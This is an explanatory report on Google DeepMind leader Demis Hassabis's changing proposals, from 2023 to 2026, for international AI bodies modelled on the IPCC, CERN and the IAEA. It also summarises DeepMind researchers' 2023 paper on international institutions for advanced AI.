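# Google DeepMind leaders' proposals for international AGI institutions modelled on CERN, the IAEA and the IPCC

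## What are the IPCC, CERN and the IAEA, and who wants versions of them for AI?

Since 2023 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, has argued that the world needs three new international bodies for very advanced AI. One would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. Another would pool research, as the European physics laboratory CERN does. The third would carry out inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. In July 2026 he published a different, more detailed plan for a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers.

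Hassabis is referring to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. This is stricter than the everyday definition. For example, a news report carried by Euronext in August 2026 explained AGI as the point at which computers "in essence become as smart as humans". A model that beat most people at most exams but lacked some ability that every healthy brain has would not yet count as AGI under Hassabis's definition. There is also no agreed test for AGI, so any institution meant to take charge of the last steps towards it would need somebody to decide when those steps had begun.

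The term "frontier model" is easier to apply. It means one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies that build such models are called frontier labs, and they include Google DeepMind (which makes the Gemini series), OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others. A model stops being a frontier model once enough better ones appear, so the set of models covered by a rule for frontier models keeps changing.

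### The IPCC

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988 to give governments regular assessments of climate science. It has 195 member countries and does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to read the published literature and write reports on it, using a fixed vocabulary to mark how certain each finding is. Thousands of other experts review the drafts. The IPCC (2024) describes the reports as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, meaning that the scientists may set out the consequences of different choices but leave the decisions to governments.

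Governments still have a large say in the wording. Each major report comes with a short Summary for Policymakers, which government delegates go through line by line with the scientists who drafted it until they agree. The scientists take part to make sure that changes to the summary stay consistent with the full report. Governments "accept" the much longer full report as a comprehensive and balanced account without debating its sentences, according to a second fact sheet from the IPCC (2024). However, its authors may later change it where it no longer matches the summary.

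De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* treats this procedure, which can look like politicians editing science, as a key element of the IPCC's perceived success because it makes member states active participants and gives them ownership of the text. A government that has agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to dismiss it at the next climate negotiation.

The IPCC is slow because a few reluctant governments can hold up everyone else. The Panel settles its budget, work programme and report outlines by consensus, as the IPCC explains on its website. The current round of assessment began in July 2023. In October 2026 delegates met in Addis Ababa and failed, for the sixth meeting running, to settle both the budget and the publication dates of the three main reports. At a resumed online session in December, they agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the dates again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC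 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

The IPCC is also short of money. Its two parent organisations make regular contributions, and the rest comes from voluntary payments by member governments and the UN climate convention. In 2025 its trust fund received 3.8 million Swiss francs and spent 6.9 million. The secretariat of the IPCC (2026) calculated that if contributions stayed at that level and spending went ahead as budgeted, the fund would be empty by the end of 2028, before the current round was finished. A US presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026, printed in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the IPCC among 66 organisations that American agencies are to leave. By March, Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) was describing the budget as under significant pressure because of the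 US withdrawal.

So the IPCC cannot compel a state to do anything: to act on a finding, to pay, or even to stay.

### CERN

After the Second World War, leading scientists, including the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, lobbied European governments for a shared laboratory that could do physics on a scale no single country could afford. CERN opened in Geneva in 1954. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describes CERN's main function as providing extremely expensive equipment, above all the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped to design and build over a decade. Physicists at CERN discovered the Higgs boson, and the World Wide Web began there as a by-product.

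CERN's legal basis is the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). A council of member states runs the organisation. Each state sends up to two delegates and has one vote, however much it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority, but a new research programme needs the votes of two-thirds of all member states, and admitting a new member needs the votes of all of them.

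Each member state's contribution to CERN depends on its national income. The 25 members owe a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026, according to CERN. That is more than 300 times what the IPCC's trust fund received in 2025. Germany, the United Kingdom and France pay just under half of the total. Estonia pays about a sixth of one per cent and has the same vote as Germany. The United States and China are not members, nor are they among the associate members, which pay less. Most of the leading AI labs are in those two countries, as Chatham House points out.

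Under its convention, CERN may have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Members are to help scientists and technical information move between countries, but no state has to hand over information if it thinks doing so would harm its security. These terms suit particle physics, where experimental results have little immediate military or commercial value, but a joint project to build AGI would probably need different ones.

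CERN's power over its members is mostly financial. A state that owes more than two years of contributions loses its vote, unless the council decides that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control. Members can still build accelerators at home, and CERN has no authority over what physicists do elsewhere. CERN is also slow to make decisions about large sums. In May 2026 the council asked CERN's management to prepare a decision on a bigger accelerator and hopes to be ready to decide by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026), a notice from the Dutch institute for particle physics.

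### The IAEA

The IAEA, founded in 1957, has two jobs that conflict slightly. It helps countries use nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming, and it checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, describes the agency in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* as a centre for cooperation and peaceful technology as well as for "safeguards".

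Safeguards are the part of the IAEA's work that interests people who think about AI. Under this system, states declare their nuclear material, keep accounts of it and let inspectors check those accounts on site. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities, and the system covered 190 states, according to the IAEA (2025). CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* lists only 181 agency members as of December 2025. The numbers can differ because the duty to admit inspectors comes from a safeguards agreement that each state signs, not from membership. CNN notes that most of these agreements are with countries that have promised not to possess nuclear weapons, so the inspections fall mainly on those countries.

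Member states pay for the agency through assessed shares of a regular budget, and add voluntary money for technical help to poorer countries. A board of 35 countries oversees its staff of about 2,500 and can report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the state has broken its safeguards agreement. The agency has no force of its own, and its inspectors cannot force their way into a site. North Korea left the agency in 1994 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Still, the agency has far more power over governments than the IPCC or CERN. It is not among the 66 organisations in the January 2026 memorandum, so it has kept American support so far, at least on paper.

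| Body | Function | Members | Who pays | Power over states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Assess published science | 195 | Parent UN bodies; voluntary contributions | None |
| CERN | Research with shared machines | 25 | Members, according to national income | Members must pay or risk losing their vote; no say over research elsewhere |
| IAEA | Inspect nuclear material; promote peaceful uses | 181 | Members' assessed shares; voluntary contributions | Inspects where a state has signed an agreement; can report breaches to the Security Council |

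AI versions of the IPCC and the IAEA are fairly easy to picture. An IPCC for AI would be an international panel that assesses the science of AI and reports to governments without making rules. An IAEA for AI would audit or inspect AI developers or states to check that they follow agreed rules. Checking developers would differ from the nuclear case, because the IAEA's agreements are with governments, whereas private companies build most frontier models.

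The middle row is more ambiguous because "CERN for AI" can mean very different projects. In a CERN for AGI, leading researchers from several countries would work together to build AGI, or at least to take the last steps towards it. A CERN for AI safety would research how to make AI safe and would not have to build AGI. Chatham House mainly discusses the safety version.

### Earlier calls for a "CERN for AI"

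The idea of a CERN for AI predates Hassabis's proposal. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, called for one in 2017. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist, took up the idea in 2018, when he helped to found CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories. Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who later chaired the UK government's AI Safety Institute, argued for an international research facility in the spring of 2023. According to Chatham House, Marcus wanted open safety research beyond the capacity of any one firm or nation, Hoos wanted a "beacon" that would draw talent from all over the world, and Hogarth wanted to move risky research into a controlled, central place without a profit motive. Hogarth's version is the closest to a CERN for AGI.

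None of the three was running a frontier lab. Hassabis was, and much of the interest in his proposals comes from that.

### Google DeepMind and Demis Hassabis

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 (SmarterX, *Hassabis and Dean Headline Google AI Leadership Changes*). For some years, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had two large AI research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. In April 2023 it merged them into Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge (The Verge Today, *Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*). The merged group makes Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and much of its search engine. It is a unit of a listed company and has no separate power to sign treaties or bind its parent.

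Hassabis also founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company within Alphabet, in 2021, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Fortune (2026), a magazine profile from early 2026 presented him as more of a scientist-philosopher than a corporate executive. That reputation helps explain why people listen to his remarks on world institutions when they might not listen to another technology executive's.

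On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job. Sundar Pichai, who heads both Google and Alphabet, announced in a message to staff, which Google published, that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet while continuing to lead Isomorphic. Pichai wrote that the new role would let Hassabis put "his full attention on actively shaping the future of AGI" (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). In Fortune, Nolan (2026) interpreted the change as formalising a move away from daily management that was already under way.

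Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, now leads the unit as senior vice-president rather than chief executive, and reports to Pichai. He oversees the development of the Gemini models, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers. Hassabis advises. From 2023 until that August, Hassabis was calling for international bodies while also in charge of the models they would study or inspect. He now has more time to argue for such bodies, but less direct control over what Google builds. Neither man's message to staff mentioned an international body or a standards body. Within ten days, however, Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) reported that Hassabis was using his move to press for independent oversight of the most powerful models.

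## What did Google DeepMind's leaders say, and how did it change?

Up to June 2026, Hassabis put forward his ideas for international bodies mostly in press interviews and on conference stages. His answers usually ran to a few sentences, so their exact wording matters in working out, for example, whether the CERN-like body he had in mind would study safety or build AGI, and whether he was recommending it or wishing it had happened.

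### October 2023: three bodies, one after another

Hassabis warned about the pace of AI before he named any institution. In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told TIME magazine that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". He compared some people in his field to experimenters who do not realise they are holding dangerous material. His interviewer recalled both remarks in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). In May 2023, Hassabis signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

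By then other people were already suggesting such institutions. A post on the OECD's AI policy website, *DeepMind: Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, mentions "repeated calls to create an IPCC, CERN or IAEA equivalent for AI" in US Senate hearings and the press. The post introduced the July 2023 paper in which DeepMind researchers and outside co-authors compared possible institutions. Hassabis took up the three existing comparisons and put them in an order.

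Hassabis proposed drawing on all three models in an interview with the Guardian shortly before the first AI safety summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park. The interview was published on 25 October 2023 as Milmo's *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (2023). "I think we have to start with something like the IPCC," Hassabis said, meaning a scientific agreement that produces reports, "and then build up from there". He said he would eventually like to see "a Cern for AI safety" that does research internationally, and then maybe "one day" some kind of equivalent of the IAEA, "which actually audits these things".

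Hassabis sounds less committed to each body on his list than to the one before, and each is more powerful than the last. He says the world has to start with the panel, he would like the laboratory, and the inspectorate is a "maybe". A government or company could have agreed with everything he said that day without doing more than funding some reports for several years.

He also told the Guardian that no existing body was "directly applicable" to AI, but that existing bodies offered "valuable lessons". This left open which parts of the IPCC, CERN or the IAEA he wanted to copy.

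He said the world had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change and could not risk the same delay with AI. The comparison fits a little awkwardly with his proposal to start with a panel like the IPCC, because the IPCC has existed since 1988 and most of the delay he was complaining about took place while it was publishing its reports. At best, the comparison supports starting with a panel and moving quickly to the next step.

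In 2023 Hassabis seemed to think there was time to build the institutions in stages. He told the newspaper that AGI was still a long way off, although "we can see the path there". He did not consider current AI systems a risk, but thought the next few generations might be once they could plan and remember.

In the same interview, Hassabis also imagined a "battery of 1,000 tests, or 10,000" that a model would have to pass to earn a safety Kitemark, modelled on the British quality mark for products. He did not say who would set the tests or whether a company could sell a model that failed them. A Kitemark is a more ordinary proposal than a new CERN, and it is closer to the standards body he proposed in 2026.

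### 2025: more cooperation, fewer institutions

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint statement that critics had already faulted for having no enforceable commitments. Hassabis told Axios there, in *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, that rules for AI only work when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder. "Just look at climate," he said. In 2023 he had used climate change to argue for moving faster on AI, but he now used it as evidence that countries were cooperating less.

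Axios reported that he had no specific proposal for international cooperation, beyond saying that it had to involve governments, companies, academics and civil society. Sixteen months earlier he had made a three-part proposal. He may just not have mentioned it in Paris, and one interview is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, but his other interviews that year were similar.

In April Perrigo asked Hassabis what kept him up at night. He named "international standards and cooperation", between companies and researchers as well as countries, "as we get towards the final steps of AGI". He thought those steps were perhaps five to ten years away. The standards would cover how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them, and how people deploy and use them. He argued that the standards should be international because an AI system built in one place can spread anywhere. He also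 wanted to prevent misuse by actors ranging from individuals to "rogue nations", and no single government can police all of them.

Hassabis mentioned neither CERN nor the IAEA in that interview, and neither appears in the accompanying profile, Perrigo's *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* (2025). The profile reports that he had played a significant role in the three government AI summits since 2023 and wanted more cooperation of that kind. He called American export controls on AI chips "fine", but hoped to avoid choices that would end in an "antagonistic kind of situation" with China. It is hard to support the controls and also avoid antagonism, because the controls are meant to stop China's AI industry from overtaking America's. Any agreement that covered most of the world's leading developers would have to include China.

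On 25 April 2025, Ibon (2025) wrote in *AGI by 2035?*, on the website DailyAI, that Hassabis was calling for two of the original three bodies, a CERN-style international hub for AGI research and an oversight body like the IAEA. Ibon did not quote Hassabis or say where he made the call. The article draws on Hassabis's TIME interview for another point, but Hassabis named neither body there. The article is therefore weak evidence for what he proposed that month, although the call for a CERN-style hub is consistent with what he said on the record in 2026.

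Hassabis is sometimes also credited with suggesting a "technical UN" in the same period. The phrase is not in either TIME article or in Ibon's, and without the original remark it is impossible to tell what such a body would have done or how it would have related to the other two.

In June he told the South by Southwest festival in London that any meaningful measure needed "some sort of international cooperation or collaboration", which looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". He asked for "smart, adaptable regulation" that could change as the technology and its problems did, according to AFP's *International agreement on AI 'hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025). He was again talking about rules, and the article mentions no new institution.

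### January 2026: would he support a pause?

CERN came up again at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to do the same.

"I think so," Hassabis replied. He said it had always been his dream that researchers would work together scientifically as AGI came close. He sometimes talked about an international equivalent of CERN, where the world's best researchers would join forces and "do the final steps" with scientific rigour. The project would include philosophers, social scientists and economists as well as technologists, who would work out together what people wanted from the technology. The exchange is transcribed in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of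 a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

Chang had asked only about companies, but Hassabis also made worldwide agreement a condition, "at least on some kind of minimum standards". He said that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be pointless without it. International cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment", he said, and that would have to change.

So Hassabis would support a pause if every other leading company and the rest of the world joined. He did not offer to pause Google DeepMind's work first, or to pause if only the American labs agreed. The words "at least" could mean that countries need not all stop building AI, provided they all accept minimum safety rules. Such rules would be much easier to agree on than a worldwide halt, but Hassabis did not say which he would accept.

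AI safety advocates applauded the answer online, but Wright called it "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects all the other players to agree soon. He is right that Hassabis risked nothing by saying it. The answer is still some evidence of Hassabis's views, because the head of a frontier lab could have said that a pause would be a mistake even if everyone joined, since it would delay cures for diseases. Hassabis instead objected that a partial pause would not work.

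The same week, Hassabis shared a stage with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and their discussion shows why the condition is so hard to meet. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Hassabis again asked for an international understanding on "minimum safety standards for deployment". He thought a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get things right, but it would need coordination "that is hard". Amodei expected AGI sooner than Hassabis did but said he preferred Hassabis's timeline.

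The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, said, "you could just slow down." Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement for both sides to slow down was very hard to enforce. He proposed stopping sales of advanced chips to China. The competition would then be between him and Hassabis, he said, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out.

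Hassabis wants the whole world to agree before anyone stops. Amodei would rather weaken China, the rival he cannot make an agreement with, and then agree on a slowdown with the remaining competitors. If his plan worked, a slowdown would need only a handful of companies and perhaps one government. But the plan would do nothing to bring China into a shared laboratory, and might well make that less likely. Minton Beddoes called a CERN-like organisation "a million years from where we are".

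### May 2026: what he would have done

By May 2026 Hassabis sounded more certain about when AGI would arrive. At Google's developer conference he said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". In an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) he said AGI could arrive in four years or sooner.

Hassabis also spoke at Stanford in the week of the conference, with the university's president, Jonathan Levin. The transcript in McDowell (2026) has his fullest account of the CERN idea. Levin asked whether the labs should still regulate themselves, given how hard they were competing. Hassabis replied that the technology had gone amazingly well but the environment around it was far from ideal. If he "could have waved a magic wand", he would have built AGI "more in a research facility, perhaps like a CERN". The best minds there would have criticised each other's ideas, tested carefully and made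 sure they understood each step before taking the next.

He said that AGI would have arrived later this way, "maybe 10 years later", but that people could have had some of the benefits before then, because the project could have turned parts of its research into specialised systems along the way. His example was AlphaFold, the protein program behind his Nobel Prize. DeepMind used it to predict the structures of about 200 million proteins and put them in a free database. He said that three million researchers in 190 countries use the database, and that it would have been hugely valuable had DeepMind kept it to itself.

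AlphaFold is good evidence that a narrow system can do a lot of good without AGI and that a company will sometimes give one away, but it is weaker evidence that a company would share the research behind its main commercial product. Hassabis also said at Stanford that DeepMind had felt obliged to release the results because AlphaFold had learned from about 150,000 protein structures that other laboratories had worked out and made public, but he described no similar obligation for Gemini.

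He said chatbots spoiled the plan. He had not expected a system to learn so much about language from the internet alone, without acting in the world or in a simulation. Once systems could do this, AI became a commercial technology that companies could scale up with engineering and money. He described what followed as "probably the most ferocious competitive environment" there had ever been.

He described the result as a prisoners' dilemma, the standard example in game theory of people who each follow their own interest and all end up worse off. Suppose two labs both want to avoid a disaster, and each could spend longer testing its next model. If both do, both are safer and neither falls behind. But if only one does, it loses ground to the other. So each is tempted to skip the extra testing whatever the other does, and both end up taking risks that neither wanted. Hassabis also saw a second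 race, between the United States and China.

This argument supports outside enforcement more than a scientific panel. The labs in the example already know the tests are worth doing, and another report on the dangers would not change what each lab gains by skipping them. An inspectorate might change that if it could penalize labs that skip the tests. A shared laboratory might too, but only if the labs stopped competing outside it.

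At Stanford, Hassabis called for "some form of government involvement" rather than any of the three bodies. He wanted regulation that could keep up with the technology and was "probably informed by the leading labs". He said that rules written two years earlier would be long out of date, and that the leading scientists would not agree even on a short list of necessary checks. He promised to say more later in the year, and did so in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

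| Date | Occasion | Bodies named | His wording | Condition or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Interview with the Guardian | IPCC, CERN for AI safety, IAEA | "start with something like the IPCC" | No existing model "directly applicable" |
| February 2025 | Paris summit (Axios) | None | "it has to be international" | Most nations must agree |
| April 2025 | TIME interview (Perrigo) | None | "international standards and cooperation" | Society may not be ready |
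| April 2025 | Occasion not given (Ibon) | CERN for AGI, IAEA | Paraphrase only | None reported |
| June 2025 | SXSW London (AFP) | None | "smart, adaptable regulation" | Cooperation "quite difficult" |
| January 2026 | Davos, Bloomberg interview (*Hassabis on the future of AI*) | CERN for AGI | "do the final steps" | World must agree, at least on minimum standards |
| January 2026 | Davos, panel with Amodei (Digital Watch) | None | "minimum safety standards for deployment" | Needs coordination "that is hard" |
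| May 2026 | Stanford (McDowell) | CERN for AGI | "perhaps like a CERN" | Needed a "magic wand" |

### From studying safety to building AGI

In 2023 Hassabis wanted a CERN for AI safety. By 2026 he was talking about a CERN for AGI, a much broader idea, though the shared name makes the change easy to miss.

A safety laboratory could study how to control AI models while Google, OpenAI and other companies kept building them. A laboratory for the last steps towards AGI makes little sense if the companies keep taking the same steps on their own, because the careful international project would then be just another competitor, and probably a slow one. For it to work as Hassabis described, the companies would have to stop at some point and either hand their work over to the project or join it.

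His public proposals changed between the two dates. In the TIME interview of April 2025, he used the phrase "final steps" about cooperation in general, and by January 2026 he was using it about CERN. He may not have changed his mind, though. At Davos he said that the joint project had "always" been his dream, and at Stanford he presented it as his plan from before chatbots took off. It is quite possible that he held both ideas in 2023 and gave the Guardian the more modest one, with a government summit a week away.

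Hassabis has been more specific about how to recognise AGI once it exists. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation with his Google colleague Manyika, he suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would want several inventions of that quality, and then exhaustive checks for weaknesses, before he was sure the system was AGI.

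But a test like this would come too late to show when a joint project should take over. Hassabis also said in that conversation that he would not be surprised if AGI still needed a few major breakthroughs on the level of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so, nobody can list the final steps in advance. Those breakthroughs would also be the discoveries a company had most reason to keep secret.

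Others have tried to work out what a CERN for AI would look like. *Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 blueprint from the think tank CFG, lists the DeepMind policy researcher Sébastien Krier among the people who gave input or feedback, but this doesn't amount to an endorsement by Google DeepMind.

### What happened to the panel and the inspectors?

Hassabis said the world had to start with a body like the IPCC, but he did not mention it in any of the later statements in the table. The IAEA comes up once, in Ibon's paraphrase. By 2026 the proposal for an inspectorate had been reduced to "minimum standards", with nobody named to check them. A body like CERN was originally meant to follow once the IPCC-style panel was working, but at Davos it was the only one of the three models mentioned.

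Hassabis has not explained the change, but one reason may be that he came to expect AGI sooner. In 2023 he said it was a long way off, in April 2025 he said five to ten years, and in May 2026 he said four years or fewer. Setting up institutions one after another takes time, and a panel that worked at the IPCC's speed might not deliver its first full assessment of AGI until after somebody had built it.

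The shorter timeline counts against a CERN for AGI too. Governments would have to found it, fund it and persuade the leading companies to take part within those same few years. That seems unlikely to be enough time if it was too little for a panel of scientists to write reports.

### From recommendation to regret

In 2023 Hassabis set out, in order, the steps governments should take next, and said, "We can't afford the same delay with AI." Later, in Paris, he said he hoped that everyone would come together "in time". In London he called cooperation difficult, and at Davos he called the joint project a "dream". By the time he spoke at Stanford, he was describing what he would have done if things had gone differently, rather than really making a proposal.

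He had not given up on international cooperation altogether. At Davos in January, he still said it would have to improve if the world wanted a rigorous approach to the final steps. At Stanford, he still hoped for "some cooperation and coordination" on safety and security, and said that the heads of the labs discussed it among themselves. He used the past tense only for the shared laboratory.

He also narrowed his view of who had to act. In Paris he said any rules had to be international, because "otherwise you'll get nations competing". At Stanford he asked for government involvement but didn't say every government had to take part, and he wanted rules that drew on what the leading labs were seeing "at the coalface". One country could start on that alone, especially if it had most of the leading labs.

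## How much of the design was worked out?

A government that wanted to set up one of the bodies Hassabis proposed would first need to know who its members are, what its mandate and powers are, who funds it, whether its staff get access to AI models, when it starts, and what happens to a company or country that refuses to take part.

The IPCC, CERN and the IAEA settled most of these questions long ago. Only the question of access to models is specific to AI. The IPCC can work from published papers, but AI companies keep their best models, and much of what they know about them, private. A panel that relied only on published research might be assessing last year's models.

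The table below applies this checklist to the four bodies that Hassabis described between October 2023 and January 2026. He named three in his interview with Milmo and described the fourth, the CERN for AGI, at Davos. According to a listener's notes on a Google DeepMind podcast that seems to date from 2024, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he said that a CERN for AI was still the best path for the last few years of the AGI project because it would improve safety. If the notes are accurate, he was talking publicly about the broader version of the idea well before 2026.

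| Question | IPCC for AI (2023) | CERN for AI safety (2023) | IAEA for AI (2023) | CERN for AGI (2024 to January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | – | International; no countries named | – | Leading researchers, with philosophers, social scientists and economists |
| Mandate | Scientific reports | Safety research | Audits of "these things" | The final steps to AGI |
| Powers | – | – | To audit; no penalty named | – |
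| Funding | – | – | – | – |
| Access to models | – | – | – | – |
| Start date | First | "Eventually" | "One day" | As AGI comes close |
| Consequence of refusal | – | – | – | – |

Seventeen of the 28 cells are empty. Hassabis did not say in any of these statements who would pay, how any of the bodies would get access to the companies' models, or what would happen to those who stayed out. Negotiators would probably spend most of their time on these points, because the answers determine who has to give up money or secrets.

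Some of the filled cells also give little detail. The start dates are all relative to something else. The members listed for the CERN for AGI are professions, whereas CERN's members are states with votes. Hassabis did not say whether China could join or whether a company could have a vote.

His interviews with Axios (2025) and Perrigo do not fill the gaps, because he named no institution in either.

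The names of the three models don't necessarily fill the gaps in the design. Hassabis had told the Guardian that no existing institution was directly applicable to AI, so we can't assume he wanted CERN's rules, such as contributions based on national income and one vote per member state. Copying all of them would also be odd, since CERN has to make its results generally available and he has argued for restricting bad actors' access to powerful AI.

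A few sentences in an interview leave little room to design an institution. Hassabis's written plan of July 2026 had a regulator to copy, FINRA, and a target of starting before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But in October 2023 he could already have drawn on a long paper on the subject that researchers at his own company had published three months earlier.

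### The 2023 institutions paper

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains the fullest design work connected with Google DeepMind. Three of its eleven authors, Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind. Miles Brundage was at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto was also a contractor there. The others included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and scholars from Oxford, Columbia, Harvard and Stanford. The acknowledgements list 21 people thanked for discussion and input, including Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, but not Hassabis.

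Ho (2023) announced the paper on Google DeepMind's website on 11 July 2023, in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*. He warned that comparisons with existing bodies are limited, since AI will be "unlike aviation, particle physics, or nuclear technology". He and his co-authors therefore first asked which benefits and risks of AI countries need to manage together, then what jobs that would involve, and finally what kind of organisation could do each job.

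"International Institutions for Advanced AI" lists eight functions that such institutions could perform. It rates each function "yes", "maybe" or "no" against four goals: spreading the benefits of AI, harmonising regulation between countries, making development and use safe, and managing geopolitical risks such as a race between states.

| Function | Rated "yes" for | Rated "maybe" for | Proposed institution |
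|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support AI safety research | – | Safety | AI Safety Project |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Benefits; safety | – | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Develop frontier AI | – | Benefits; safety; geopolitics | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Distribute AI and enable access to it | Benefits | Safety; geopolitics | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Set safety norms and standards | Harmonisation; safety | – | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
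| Help countries to apply the standards | Harmonisation; safety | – | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Monitor compliance | Geopolitics | Safety | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Control inputs, such as chips, data and models | Geopolitics | Safety | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

The only two functions without a "yes" are the two that a CERN for AI might perform. International safety research has one "maybe", for safety itself. Ho and colleagues think it could be worthwhile if it sped up progress or spread the results further, but they are not sure it would do either. Developing frontier AI internationally has three "maybes". Setting standards, by comparison, has two "yeses".

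They found existing international efforts for only three of the eight functions. The OECD, the G7 and others were working to build consensus, two international standards bodies had begun work on norms, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were restricting exports of chips or chip-making equipment to China.

### A scientific commission and a standards agency

The Commission on Frontier AI is the paper's counterpart to the IPCC. Its other precedents are the equivalent panel for biodiversity and the scientific panel that studies the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol. Ho and colleagues want such a body because countries may have to act on some dangers before they appear, and are unlikely to do so while experts disagree about whether the dangers are real.

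The same disagreement makes the Commission's work hard. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries, who drew on 14,000 scientific papers. In 2023, the body of research on the risks of advanced AI was much smaller. The Commission could try to compensate by holding conferences, publishing research agendas and agreeing on a common vocabulary, as the biodiversity panel did. But it would then be helping to create the science it was supposed to assess.

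Politicisation is the other main obstacle. If governments nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, political interests can shape the result, and AI lacks a mature discipline like climate science to limit their influence. Wide membership would make the Commission more legitimate, but Ho and colleagues doubt that a broadly representative body could effectively build a meaningful consensus. They still judge the aim "worthwhile in most circumstances", but suggest that smaller, less formal panels of advisers might keep up with AI better.

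The proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety standards for the most advanced AI and help countries apply them. It might also check whether countries comply. The IAEA is only one of its precedents. Others include the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel standards, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering.

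The least intrusive form of checking would be for countries to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO and the FATF go further and examine whether a country has adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. The most intrusive option, comparable to IAEA safeguards, would be to detect and inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues attribute this idea to "some observers" and warn that states will find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring.

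They think large AI projects are easier to detect while training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute. But they also cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. An inspectorate that monitored only the largest data centres could therefore detect the first dangerous model of a given kind but miss similar models that smaller groups built a few years later.

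The organisation would also have to write standards fast enough to keep up with AI, and decide which models to apply them to when last year's frontier models are already widely available. Above all, states would need a reason to join. Ho and colleagues answer this last question on the checklist, which Hassabis left open. Members could refuse to import AI from countries without the organisation's certificate, much as states can close their airspace to flights from countries without ICAO certification. Countries that stayed out could also lose access to advanced AI or to compute.

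This might work on a country that buys its AI from abroad, but it is much weaker against the United States or China, which have their own frontier labs. According to the paper, the organisation "may be valuable" if the dangers are global and countries cannot protect themselves by technical means alone. Much would depend on its membership. A small group of like-minded countries could make decisions faster, but might find it harder to bring in other countries later.

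### Sharing frontier AI, and making it safe

The Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or build frontier AI and share it with countries that could not afford to develop their own. Ho and colleagues liken it to Gavi, which buys vaccines in bulk for poorer countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. They also compare it to bodies that hold a dangerous technology on everyone's behalf. One is the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for states whose normal supply fails. Another is the Atomic Development Authority, an international owner for nuclear technology that was proposed after the Second World War but never created.

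The Collaborative could pay existing labs for access to their models instead of training its own. It could pool money from member states and development programmes, which is one of the few details about funding in the paper. More speculatively, its technology could be a reward for countries that accepted limits on military AI. It could also make a race less dangerous, because a country that fell behind would still have a share in a powerful technology.

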